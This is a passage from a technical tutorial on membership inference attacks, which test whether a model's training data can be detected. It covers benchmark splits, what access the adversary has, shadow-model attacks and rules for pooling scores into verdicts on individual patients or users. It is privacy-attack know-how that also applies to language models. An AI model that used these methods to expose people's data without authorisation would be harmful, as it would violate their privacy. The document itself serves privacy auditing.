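| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.577 | 0.640 |

On the first three benchmarks, access to the model appears to give an attack no advantage. An attack could score 0.94 on VL-MIA-Flickr without detecting any memorization, so the published score isn't evidence of a leak. One image benchmark, LAION-MI, held up well. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier found 1.11% of its members, about as many as guessing would.

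For this test, the hospital has to put all of a patient's recordings in the same fold. Otherwise the classifier can learn from some of patient 7's recordings that patient 7 is a member and recognise patient 7 in the rest, which would make even a perfectly random split appear to fail. With only 12 patients on each side, the classifier's AUC has a standard error of about 0.12 when the two groups don't differ, so scores of 0.40 or 0.60 are unremarkable. Shuffling the member labels many times and repeating the test shows the range of scores that chance produces. Passing the test with so few patients rules out only large differences between the groups.

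The features should include whatever the attack uses. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) attacks language models using only the last seven tokens of each text, so it checks whether those seven tokens look alike in the two groups.

A classifier on simple features can still miss a difference that matters to the attack. For instance, the test patients might have irregular heartbeats that are hard for any model to predict. To check for this, the hospital can train a second model on the auxiliary patients alone and run the same attack on it. If the attack still separates the training patients from the test patients, it is picking up a difference between the two groups other than training, because the second model was trained on neither.

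### When the split is already fixed

Outsiders can't randomly assign users to sets, but they can choose members and non-members that match. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. Earlier benchmarks often used dates to separate members from non-members. WikiMIA-24, for example, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2024.

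For each of nine kinds of text, Shi and colleagues collected non-members from the same source as the training data. They discarded any candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training corpus. They then chose the same number of members from the training data, with nearly the same total length and similar wording, and matched dates and quality where they could. A classifier given only the set of words in each text scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text.

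With these controls in place, the best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Two attacks reached that score, and one of them was among the simplest, an old method that compares the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on purpose-built maths problems, compared with 0.59 on everything else. The controls removed a false signal, but a strong real one remained for some of the data, so we can't conclude that these models keep their training data private.

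Shi and colleagues also made a version in which they drew the members at random from the training data, without matching. This changed the AUCs by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of a plain loss-based attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression method by 0.31. A bad split can therefore hide a real leak or create the appearance of one, so a low score shouldn't reassure a hospital until the split has passed its test.

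The other option is to reweight the non-members so that they resemble the members. Even and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a record is a member from its content alone, then give each non-member a weight of p/(1 − p). A test recording that looks 80% likely to be a member counts four times, and one that looks 20% likely counts a quarter. On the noisy photographs, reweighting lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 from the fair comparison. On the press statements, it lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, which matches the fair comparison.

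Reweighting works only if every kind of member also appears among the non-members. It fails if all the training patients came from one campus, all the test patients came from another, and each campus's machines leave a recognisable mark on the recordings. If each person's heartbeat is distinctive, reweighting also can't replace the held-back recordings, because no weighting can make a stranger's recording stand in for a training patient's.

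## Stating what the adversary may access

A good split determines which patients can appear in the challenge, but the hospital still has to decide what else the adversary gets. This decision can matter as much as the choice of attack. Papers often describe the adversary's access with a term such as "black-box", which has several meanings. A game is easier to check and repeat if it lists each kind of access and states whether the adversary has it.

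### What the model returns

Salem and colleagues describe query access as an oracle. The adversary sends an input, and the challenger runs the model on it and returns an answer without revealing the model's weights. The adversary's level of access depends on what the answer is defined to include.

Suppose the hospital's model f sorts recordings into three diagnoses. For a recording x, it gives probabilities of 0.70 for a normal rhythm, 0.25 for atrial fibrillation and 0.05 for anything else. The correct diagnosis, y, is atrial fibrillation.

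| Oracle | Definition | Answer for x |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | f(x) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Loss | −ln f(x)_y | 1.39 |
| Top label only | The class with the highest probability | "Normal" |

An adversary who has the full probabilities and knows y can work out the other two answers. Some interfaces reveal only part of the probabilities, such as the text generators Song and Shmatikov consider, which show an auditor only a few top-ranked words. For a language model, the equivalent of the loss is the log-probability (or likelihood) of a text, and Zhu and Yang point out that many commercial services don't provide even that. A service can't withhold a forecasting model's loss in this way. The adversary in Johansson and colleagues' games sees the forecast and already knows what happened next, so it can calculate the error itself.

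An adversary who sees only the model's top label can still attempt membership inference. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) estimate how much a record must change before the model's label flips, and guess that the records needing the largest changes are members. The reasoning is clearest for a simple two-class model whose confidence depends on w·x + b, where w and b are its weights. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every record, this distance gives the same information as the confidence score.

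On image classifiers, this attack did at least as well as one that had access to the probabilities, but it used about 2,500 queries per record. Defences that add noise to the probabilities without changing the labels barely affected it. However, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested small, heavily overfitted models and measured average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether label-only attacks can find members at very low false positive rates.

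A limit on queries can therefore matter more than hiding the probabilities. In Salem and colleagues' version, the challenger counts the queries, and the oracle returns the top label for the first N and nothing after that. If N = 1, the adversary can't search for the decision boundary and has little evidence beyond whether the label is correct.

The definition of a user-level game must also specify whether the query limit N applies to each record or to each user. At 2,500 queries per recording, a label-only attack on a patient with 100 recordings needs 250,000 queries. Johansson and colleagues cut each person's data into 14,881 windows, so a limit of 1,000 queries per person would let the adversary test fewer than 7% of them, even at one query each.

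### From queries to weights

White-box access means that the adversary has the model's weights. The adversary can then run any of the oracles without limit and inspect the model's internal computations. A hospital that installs its model on other clinics' computers gives them white-box access, even if its web interface shows users less. An outsider who copies a model through queries gets close to white-box access.

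How much the weights help is disputed. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that they don't help at all. They assume that training produces weights w with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the total loss on the training records and T measures how random the training is. Adding a record z to the training set adds its loss, ℓ(w, z), to L. Therefore

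P(w | z in training) / P(w | z not in training) = c · exp(−ℓ(w, z)/T),

where c doesn't depend on w. The weights affect the ratio only through the loss on z, and a loss oracle already provides that. (The factor c reflects how difficult the record is, which attackers can estimate with shadow models.)

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject the assumption in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few records at a time and doesn't produce weights with those probabilities. Under a more realistic description of training, the best attack also uses the gradient of the loss on z and the curvature of the loss around the final weights, both calculated from the weights. An attack built on this result beat earlier attacks in simple settings.

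That attack suits an auditor better than an outsider, because the exact formula also uses the gradient on all the other training records. Its derivation also assumes that z isn't an outlier, although outliers are often the records most at risk. Jebreel and Sánchez describe the gains so far from white-box access as marginal. Still, a hospital that releases its model's weights shouldn't treat a black-box result as an upper limit on what the recipients could learn.

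Grey-box access covers a range between these two levels. For example, the adversary might know the model's architecture or which public model the hospital fine-tuned. But neither "black-box" nor "grey-box" has a settled meaning. *LeakBoost* (2026) and *ReproMIA* (2026), which both propose new attacks, define black-box access differently. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) and *DIME* (2026) each use "grey-box" in their own way. The first attacks models that look for security flaws in code, and the second attacks diffusion models (image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step).

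| Source | "Black-box" | "Grey-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Top label only | Confidence scores |
| Salem and colleagues | Confidence scores or top label | Query access plus partial knowledge, such as the architecture |
| *LeakBoost* | Labels or confidence scores | Not defined |
| *ReproMIA* | Raw scores, probabilities or loss | Not defined |
| *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* | Raw scores, confidence and loss | The same, plus the model's intermediate features |
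| *DIME* | Not defined | The model's noise estimate for any noisy input and step the adversary chooses |
| Johansson and colleagues | Forecasts, with the architecture and training procedure known | Not defined |

An attack that uses confidence scores is black-box under the definition of Salem and colleagues but grey-box under that of Mahloujifar and colleagues. Comparing two "black-box" results therefore requires knowing what the oracle returned in each.

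### Several versions of the same model

In federated learning, participants receive an updated joint model after every round of training. The game must therefore give the adversary one oracle per round rather than a single oracle for the finished model. Suri and colleagues' round-by-round attack on handwriting data needs such a series, with each oracle returning prediction probabilities.

In joint training, each partner receives the model's weights every round, so a hospital that distrusts its partners should give the game's adversary white-box access to every version. The hospital should also state whether the adversary sees each partner's individual updates, because attacks on them can reveal a great deal about the training data. A hospital that trains alone but retrains its model every month and publishes each version similarly exposes a series of versions to the adversary.

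### What the adversary knows

An adversary needs to know something about how the hospital trained its model in order to build shadow models that resemble it. Johansson and colleagues give the adversary the architecture and all the training settings. Song and Shmatikov also consider an auditor who doesn't know the settings and varies them across shadow models instead. Unlike an auditor inside the hospital, who can use the real settings, an outsider may have to guess them.

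When records are grouped by user, describing the dataset's size takes two numbers, the number of users and the number of records from each. An adversary who knows only that the hospital used 6,000 recordings can't tell whether they came from 60 patients or 600. If the adversary trains shadow models on the wrong number of patients, it could set the threshold too high or too low, because models trained on fewer people tend to reveal more about each person.

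Games also differ in how much access they give the adversary to the population distribution π. Yeom and colleagues give the adversary π itself, while Carlini and colleagues only let it draw samples from π, though without a limit. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) gives the adversary exactly m samples, which is closer to what an outsider could collect. If another hospital supplies those samples, they come from a distribution similar to π rather than π itself, and the game's definition should include that too.

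Papers differ on whether the adversary may already know some members. *DIME* allows labelled examples of members and non-members, provided the examples don't depend on the secret bit. Suri and colleagues set their thresholds using a few people whose membership status is known. Jebreel and Sánchez allow only thresholds set on shadow models.

Each position makes sense for a different adversary. A clinic might well know that five patients took part because they told it, but it wouldn't know every participant. The hospital should state how many known members it gives the adversary and take them from patients who never appear in the challenge, because an adversary that knows one of patient 7's recordings was in training already knows the answer to the user-level game for that patient.

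The adversary may also have a reference model that wasn't trained on the target's data, though this can be hard to guarantee. Kandpal and colleagues used a public language model as their reference model and acknowledge that they struggled to find collections of users' texts that weren't already in such models' training data.

Most games set no limit on the adversary's computing power. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) on CIFAR-10 photographs takes about six days on an A100 chip. The paper's own attack needs less than 5% of the computation of the leading attacks because it trains its shadow models to copy the target's outputs. But it must query the target on much of the adversary's own data, so a strict query limit could rule it out. A game that limits only computation or only queries may therefore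 favour the attack that relies on the other.

### Sampling the population but not the user

Johansson and colleagues let the adversary sample records from π but not from π_u, the distribution of the target user's records. In a user-level game, the adversary already holds some of the user's records, so it may not be obvious why a few more would matter.

Suppose patient 7 has a very regular heartbeat that any model can predict. The hospital's model has a loss of 0.3 on the challenge recordings, and its typical loss on patients it hasn't seen is 0.6. An adversary with samples only from π might take the low loss as a sign of membership. An adversary who can sample π_u can also test the model on new recordings of patient 7. If the loss on the new recordings is also 0.3, the patient's regular heartbeat could explain the low loss. If it is 0.5, the lower loss on the challenge recordings suggests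 that the model trained on them.

Sampling π_u lets the adversary compare the model's predictions on the disputed recordings with its predictions on new recordings from the same patient, and so allow for how predictable the patient is. This comparison fails if the model has learned the patient's heartbeat so well that it predicts new recordings equally well. The adversary could also train shadow models on patient 7's heartbeat before the challenge arrives. Without access to π_u, the adversary has a harder task, closer to that of an outsider who has only the disputed recordings.

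In a small population, though, sampling from π can indirectly give the adversary access to π_u. If π covers the hospital's 60 patients equally, 6,000 draws include about 100 recordings of each patient. An adversary who holds some of patient 7's recordings may be able to recognise the others among these draws. The hospital can prevent this by drawing the adversary's samples only from the auxiliary patients.

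In the user inference game, the adversary's samples from π_u are the challenge itself. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) adds that detecting the target's distribution doesn't prove that the target contributed if another contributor's records have exactly the same distribution. Such a match is unlikely with heart recordings, but more plausible with short, standardised records such as meter readings from similar flats.

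### When the adversary trains its shadow models

In the standard record-level game, the challenger hands over one record and the adversary answers. The definition doesn't state whether the adversary trains its shadow models before or after it sees the record. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, by Du, Li and colleagues, makes the timing explicit with a game about many records at once:

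1. The challenger draws a training set D, trains a model on it and gives the adversary query access.
2. The challenger picks a random subset of D, draws more records from the population, and sends the adversary both groups mixed together. This is the query set.
3. The adversary returns the records in the query set that it believes were in D.

In an online attack, the adversary may train shadow models after step 2, so it can include records from the query set in their training data. For each of those records, it can compare "in" models, which trained on the record, with "out" models, which didn't. In an offline attack, it must finish training the shadow models before step 2. The query records are unlikely to be in the training data by chance, so it has only "out" models.

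*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* uses the terms "adaptive" and "non-adaptive" instead of "online" and "offline". In computer science, an online algorithm usually handles requests as they arrive, which sounds more like the offline attack.

LiRA shows what the in models add. It converts the model's confidence p in the correct label into a score, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to the shadow models' scores on each record. Suppose the target model scores 2.5 on each of two recordings, the out models' scores on both have a mean of 1, and all the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

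| Recording | Mean score, in models | Online: likelihood of 2.5 if a member, divided by its likelihood if not | Offline: share of out models expected to score below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 93% |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 93% |

The offline attack treats the recordings alike because it only compares their scores with those of non-members, for which 2.5 is high. The online attack also measures how much training on each recording raises its score. Training raises the score a lot for recording A and hardly at all for recording B, so the high score is much stronger evidence of membership for A.

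Offline attacks try to make up for the lack of in models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) approximates the in models' half of the comparison from the out models. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* finds records similar to the target in the adversary's own data and checks how shadow models behave after training on them. The loss from working offline can be modest. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, offline LiRA's true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online version's at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

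The query set creates a problem when the data comes in groups. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* shows that an adversary can use its most confident guesses to improve the others. The adversary treats the records it is most confident about as known members, trains new shadow models accordingly, and tests the remaining records again. On handwritten digits, at a false positive rate of 0.001%, this found more than five times as many members as LiRA.

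A user split may make the adversary's task much easier. If the query set contains 100 windows from one patient, and the hospital trained on either all of them or none, the adversary can pool the evidence and give all 100 the same answer. This is the user-level game, even if the hospital reports the result as record-level. The hospital can avoid this by including only one record per patient in each query set, or by requiring the adversary to judge each record separately.

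### Online attacks on a whole user

When the unit is a user, an online adversary trains some shadow models on all of the user's records and others on none of them. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' attack on word embeddings, the adversary builds k datasets that include the target's emails and k that don't, trains a model on each, and compares how the two groups of models represent the target's words.

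Splitting one patient's recordings between the two groups would spoil the comparison. Suppose a shadow model trains on half of patient 7's windows, and the adversary uses it as an out model for the other half. The model has learned patient 7's heartbeat, so it scores better on the other half than a model trained without that patient would. This brings the in and out scores closer together, and the adversary is likely to miss members.

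Johansson and colleagues keep each person's data together. For the online attack, they train each of 64 shadow models on data from a random half of the 40 people in the training and test groups, so about 32 models are trained on any given person's data. For the offline attack, they train the shadow models on data from the auxiliary group.

The online version suits an internal audit, where the hospital already holds everyone's recordings and wants to know how bad the leak could be. It also suits an adversary who has the pool from which the hospital selected its training data and wants to know which patients were selected. For example, a registry that supplied records on 40 patients might want to know which 20 the hospital used.

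The access that online attacks assume is too generous for most outsiders. Du and colleagues note that critics call these attacks unrealistic because each new batch of membership questions requires new shadow models. That objection is weaker if the adversary cares about only one person and has the resources to train models for that purpose. Mahloujifar and colleagues' adversary needs only the target's emails and other emails from elsewhere. The adversary in Johansson and colleagues' online attack, by contrast, holds the data of all 40 candidates, which includes the whole training set. The hospital should therefore report separately whether the adversary may train on the target's records and whether it may train on the other candidates' records.

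### The complete list

The table gives each item for the hospital's three games. If a cell allows more than one option, the hospital should state which one it used.

| Item | Record-level game | User-level game | User inference game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | One recording and its label | A set of one patient's recordings, which may be the training recordings | m fresh recordings from π_u, none used in training |
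| Model | A named oracle, or the weights | Same | Same |
| Query limit | Per recording | Per patient | Per patient |
| Versions of the model | Final only, or every round | Same | Same |
| Training algorithm and architecture | Known, or guessed by an outsider | Same | Same |
| Dataset size | Number of patients and recordings per patient | Same | Same |
| Samples from π | From auxiliary patients only | Same | Same |
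| Samples from π_u | None beyond the challenge | None beyond the challenge | The m challenge recordings |
| Known members and non-members | From patients outside the challenge | Same | Same |
| Reference model | Not trained on the recording | Not trained on any of the patient's recordings | Not trained on any of the patient's recordings |
| Online shadow models | With and without the recording | With and without all of the patient's recordings | With and without some of the fresh recordings, then tested on the rest |
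| Offline shadow models | Never on the recording; state whether on the patient's others | Never on the patient | Never on the patient |

A paper's experiments may use access that its stated game doesn't grant. Common mismatches include the following:

- The game draws the challenge from π_u, but the experiment hands over the training records themselves, as in Johansson and colleagues' user-level game.
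- The game hands over one user's records, but the shadow models train on every candidate's data. This applies to the online attacks in the same paper.
- The game provides no known members, but an attack needs them. One of the older attacks that Johansson and colleagues use for comparison trains its classifiers on known members of the target's training set.
- The attacker is supposed to be an outsider, but the threshold comes from the target model's own training data.
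- The attacker may not know the model's architecture, but the reference model is the one that the target started from. Kandpal and colleagues explicitly allow this, so their attacker knows more than "black-box" suggests.
- The paper describes a commercial service, but the attack reads probabilities that the service doesn't return.

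## Combining record scores into a verdict on a user

Most membership attacks score one record at a time. In a game about a patient, the adversary therefore has a score for each recording and must combine them into a single answer. Researchers use several rules for this, and different rules can rank the same two patients in opposite orders.

### Why weak evidence adds up

Suppose an attack's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for patients outside the training data and d for patients in it. Suppose also that each patient's scores are independent and that the adversary adds up n of them.

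- The sum averages 0 for an outsider and nd for a training patient.
- The variances of independent scores add, so the sum has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n.
- The separation between the two groups, in standard deviations, is nd/√n = d√n.

The difference between a random training patient's sum and a random outsider's has a mean of nd and a variance of 2n. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so if the scores follow a bell curve,

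AUC = Φ(d√n / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With d = 0.1, one recording gives an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A hundred recordings give 0.76, and 1,000 give 0.99.

### When a patient's scores move together

Real scores from one patient are rarely independent, since some patients' heartbeats are easier to predict than others'. Let r be the correlation between any two scores from the same patient, among patients with the same membership status. The variance of the sum is then n × [1 + (n − 1)r], and the separation drops to

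d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r).

The n recordings are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, 1,000 recordings are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above ten. The table gives the AUC for d = 0.1.

| Recordings | Independent scores | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
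| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The adversary can raise this ceiling by improving the score, but not by adding recordings. It can use shadow models that never trained on a patient to estimate how predictable that patient is, then subtract this estimate from the patient's scores. If this reduced r from 0.1 to 0.01, the AUC for 1,000 recordings would rise from 0.59 to at least 0.75.

Overlapping windows cause a milder problem, because only nearby windows share data. Johansson and colleagues cut 15,000 time steps per person into 14,881 windows of 120 steps. If the correlation between two windows' scores came only from overlap and were proportional to the number of steps they share, those windows would be equivalent to about 124 independent ones, roughly the number that fit end to end.

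### Evidence from real and simplified models

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, analysed a simple linear classifier whose inputs include 900 features of pure noise. They calculated that, with 50,000 training records, an adversary who tests one record is right 52.6% of the time, while an owner who tests the whole training set is almost certain to be right. A larger training set weakens the signal in each record but gives the owner more records to combine, and the two effects cancel. By the same reasoning, a patient who supplies a fixed share of the data stays equally exposed as the dataset grows.

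Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how averaging scores over more text affects detection, using the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. They combined ten existing attack scores into one for each paragraph, then compared the average for a collection of documents with the average for known non-members. On scientific papers, the AUC was 0.528 for single paragraphs, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. On Wikipedia, it rose from 0.523 for paragraphs to 0.844 for collections.

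By the formula above, raising the AUC from 0.528 for one paragraph to 0.943 takes about 500 independent paragraphs, but 500 papers contain about 3,500. Elsewhere the paper gives the paragraph AUC as 0.557, which would reduce the number needed to about 120. Correlation between paragraphs probably explains part of the difference.

Pooling doesn't help if the individual scores don't distinguish members from non-members. On a smaller Pythia model whose paragraph scores were close to chance, the AUC barely reached 0.55 with 500 documents. Puerto and colleagues suggest that pooling is worthwhile once the AUC for paragraphs exceeds 0.51.

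The collections also overlap, because 1,000 come from each of two limited pools of documents. Any chance difference between the pools affects every collection, and combining scores amplifies that difference just as it amplifies real evidence. This may be why the AUC on Hacker News comments varied so much, with a mean of 0.709 and a standard deviation of 0.34 over five runs.

### Seven rules and two patients

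Suppose patients A and B have four recordings each. Each recording has an invented score, measured in standard deviations above the non-member average. Recordings used in training score 1 on average.

- Patient A: 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1
- Patient B: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7

| Rule | What the adversary does | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood ratios | Adds the log of how much likelier each score is for a member | 1.2 | 1.1 | A |
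| Product | Multiplies the membership probabilities | 0.056 | 0.104 | B |
| Mean | Averages the scores | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |
| Median | Takes the middle score | 0.15 | 0.80 | B |
| Vote | Counts scores above 0.5 | 1 | 4 | B |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the lowest quarter and averages the rest | 1.10 | 0.80 | A |
| Capped Fisher | Averages how rare each score is among non-members, up to a cap | 1.31 | 1.52 | B |

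If the records are independent and the adversary knows the score distributions for members and non-members, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best possible rule is to sum the records' log-likelihood ratios and compare the total with a threshold. In the bell-curve model, a score s has a log-likelihood ratio of d·s − d²/2, so for patients with the same number of recordings, the sum gives the same ranking as the mean score.

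The two rules differ when some recordings are more revealing than others. Suppose training shifts the scores of ten unusual recordings by one standard deviation and leaves the patient's other 90 unchanged. The mean gives all 100 equal weight and reaches an AUC of 0.76, while log-likelihood ratios give the 90 no weight and reach 0.99. This improvement requires the adversary to know which recordings are revealing, and finding out usually means training shadow models with and without them.

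The median protects against a single extreme score, but it is less precise than the mean. For independent, normally distributed scores, the median of 1,000 recordings is about as informative as the mean of 637. Voting loses a similar amount of precision when d is small and the cutoff is halfway between the two groups, because each vote records only which side of the cutoff a score falls on. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) makes the same objection to yes-or-no comparisons when it combines evidence about a single record.

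If the adversary gets only yes-or-no answers, and these are independent and equally reliable, the best statistic is the number of yes answers. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) proves this as part of its work on attacking systems that look up documents before answering.

However, a majority is often the wrong cutoff. Suppose an attack flags 2% of training recordings and 1% of others. Out of 1,000 independent recordings, it flags about 20 for a training patient and ten for an outsider, with a standard deviation of three to four. The counts separate the two patients fairly well, but both are far below a majority.

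### Multiplying probabilities can reverse the order

To simplify, Johansson and colleagues assume that a user's records are independent and multiply the records' membership probabilities. They describe the product as the likelihood that the user's data was in training. But even when the records are independent, a product of probabilities is not a product of likelihood ratios.

Suppose one patient's two recordings have membership probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another's both have 0.45.

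| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Membership probabilities | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 9 and 0.25 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Product of odds | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| Combined probability | 69% | 40% |

The product of probabilities ranks the second patient higher, although both of that patient's recordings are slight evidence against membership. Unlike the odds, it leaves out how likely the same evidence would be if the patient were a non-member. If the attack assumes that members and non-members are equally common, each recording's odds equal its likelihood ratio, and the adversary can multiply them. If the attack assumes that members are rare, the adversary has to divide each recording's odds by the prior odds of membership, multiply the results, and apply the prior odds once to the patient. Otherwise, an adversary with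 100 recordings would count the prior 100 times.

Whether the product rule is correct therefore depends on what the attack's scores mean. In Johansson and colleagues' online version of LiRA, the score is already a likelihood ratio, so multiplying is right for independent records. Their deep-learning attack produces probabilities, so it should multiply odds instead. (Their heavily overlapping windows break the independence assumption in both cases.)

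Raw products also shrink as the number of recordings grows. Ten recordings at 0.6 each have a product of 0.006, while five at 0.4 each have a product of 0.010, so the patient with weaker evidence scores higher. Patients with different numbers of recordings therefore can't share a threshold. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same number of windows. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would correct for the number of recordings but still rank the two patients in the table in the wrong order.

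Summed log odds rank those patients correctly, but the sums also vary more when a patient has more recordings. To hold the false positive rate at a stated level, the hospital should set its threshold using non-members with about as many recordings as the patient being tested.

### Trimming the scores

Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, define a game in which the challenge is a range of possible records, such as all photographs of one person. The adversary must decide whether the range contains at least one training record. To do so, the adversary samples records from the range, scores them, discards some of the scores and averages the rest.

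The highest score alone can be misleading. One training record is enough to make the answer yes, but the sample may not contain that record, and membership attacks sometimes give high scores to strange inputs. Tao and Shokri therefore choose which scores to drop based on where the samples come from. They drop the lowest scores for real photographs, because those are the least informative, and the highest for artificially altered records, because those are more likely to be false alarms. The adversary chooses how many scores to drop by testing on its own models.

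Their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is close to the user inference game. They trained a model to recognise facial attributes on half of each member celebrity's photographs and gave the adversary the other half, between one and 18 per person. The adversary dropped the lowest quarter of the scores. This raised the AUC by 5.4 percentage points over the same attack on a single photograph. On shopping records, small photographs and news sentences, the gains were 2.6, 4.1 and 1.2 points.

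Despite the gain on CelebA, the share of celebrities that the attack identified at a 1% false positive rate fell from 1.69% to 1.44%. The comparison was with a single photograph, so it doesn't separate the benefit of trimming from that of using several photographs.

### Capping each document's contribution

Liu, Zou and Zhu compared trimming directly with other rules when they tested capped Fisher. Capped Fisher judges a source from documents that the model never trained on, and is named after Fisher's method, a standard way to combine several p-values. To use it, the auditor needs two separate groups of sources known not to have participated.

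1. Score each of the target's documents by how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, per token.
2. Find the share of the first group's documents that score at least as high, giving every source in the group equal weight. Call this share q.
3. Convert q to −log q, so that rarer scores count for more, but treat any q below 0.05 as 0.05. No document can then contribute more than 3.0.
4. Average the contributions to get the target's score.
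5. Calculate the same score for each source in the second group. If k of its L sources score at least as high as the target, the p-value is (1 + k)/(L + 1).
6. Accuse the target if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false positive rate.

The cap favours repeated evidence over one extreme result. Suppose one source's two documents both have q = 0.15, while another's have q = 0.01 and q = 1. Without the cap, the first source scores 1.90 and the second 2.30. The cap lowers the second score to 1.50, so the first source ranks higher.

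The table gives the AUC for each rule on the same document scores.

| Collection | Mean | Highest score | Trimmed mean | Fisher without cap | Capped Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.644 | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.646 |
| CC News | 0.631 | 0.595 | 0.623 | 0.633 | 0.635 |
| Enron | 0.807 | 0.722 | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| Chromium | 0.618 | 0.553 | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

Capped Fisher had the highest AUC in every collection, though by a very small margin on Reddit. Trimming gave no consistent advantage over the plain mean. Using only a source's highest score did much worse than using the mean, which suggests that a source's participation affects many of its documents a little rather than one document a lot. Liu, Zou and Zhu repeated each comparison with 500 different divisions of the non-participants but fine-tuned only one model per collection, so the small differences might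 not hold for another model.

A higher AUC didn't always mean more correct accusations. With a 10% target for false positives, capped Fisher found 24.1% of participants on CC News and the mean found 20.9%, but on Enron capped Fisher found 32.9% and the mean found 41.6%. Part of the gap on Enron arose because there were only 50 known non-participants. Capped Fisher split them into two groups and had only the 25 in the second group for calculating p-values, so its p-values were multiples of 1/26 and the highest usable cutoff below 10% was 7.7%. The mean doesn't need the first group, so it could use all 50 and get much closer to 10%.

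If a small hospital divided its 24 auxiliary patients into two groups of 12, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/13, or 7.7%, so it could never accuse anyone at the 5% level. It would need at least 19 patients in the second group, leaving only five to establish which scores are unusual.

### Training a classifier on each patient's summary

Averaging a user's record scores discards information about their spread. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) raises this concern about documents, where the signal may lie in the distribution of a model's predictions for individual tokens. The adversary could instead compute several statistics of each user's scores and train a classifier on users whose membership it knows.

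Wang and colleagues tested this on ECG encoders, models that turn heart recordings into features for other software to use. They trained four kinds of encoder on each of five collections of recordings. Two of their three attacks used only window scores. The simpler one averaged a patient's 50 highest scores, and the other gave a small neural network the mean, standard deviation, maximum and 90th percentile of the patient's scores.

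The classifier had a higher AUC in nine of the 20 combinations, a lower AUC in ten, and the same AUC in one. For one encoder, it raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.667 on SHAREE, the collection with by far the most windows. For the same type of encoder on BUTQDB, which has far fewer patients, it lowered the AUC from 0.944 to 0.722. Wang and colleagues suggest that a classifier helps when the evidence is spread across several statistics and can hurt when one score already captures it. Another likely reason for the poor result on BUTQDB is that the classifier had too few patients to learn from.

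Averaging the top 50 scores can also produce higher averages for patients with longer recordings. Wang and colleagues took up to 2,000 windows per patient, but a half-hour recording, typical of one of their collections, yields only about 360. Even if no patient was in training and all scores followed the same normal distribution, the top 50 scores would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for a patient with 2,000 windows and 1.6 for a patient with 360. All the non-members came from different collections than the members, so differences in length or equipment could have affected the results. The hospital can remove the length effect by drawing the same number of windows from every patient.

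### Choosing a rule

When each patient has only a few recordings, summing the recordings' log-likelihood ratios is usually the best choice, because there is too little data to average away the noise. The adversary should focus on estimating how each recording would score if the model had been trained on it and if it had not. If the adversary can't train the shadow models this requires, the mean of the recordings' scores is a reasonable substitute.

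The mean works well with many recordings if training shifts most of the scores by a similar amount. Capped Fisher is worth trying if extreme scores are a problem and the hospital has enough known non-members. A classifier needs many patients whose membership is known, and extra windows from the same few patients don't make up for having too few patients.

When records are overlapping windows, the adversary can average the windows within each recording, then combine the recordings. It should set the threshold using patient-level scores, because a formula that treats windows as independent will greatly overstate the evidence. Capped Fisher's false positive guarantee holds under any dependence between documents from the same source, because its final step compares whole sources. The adversary can also use this step with the mean.

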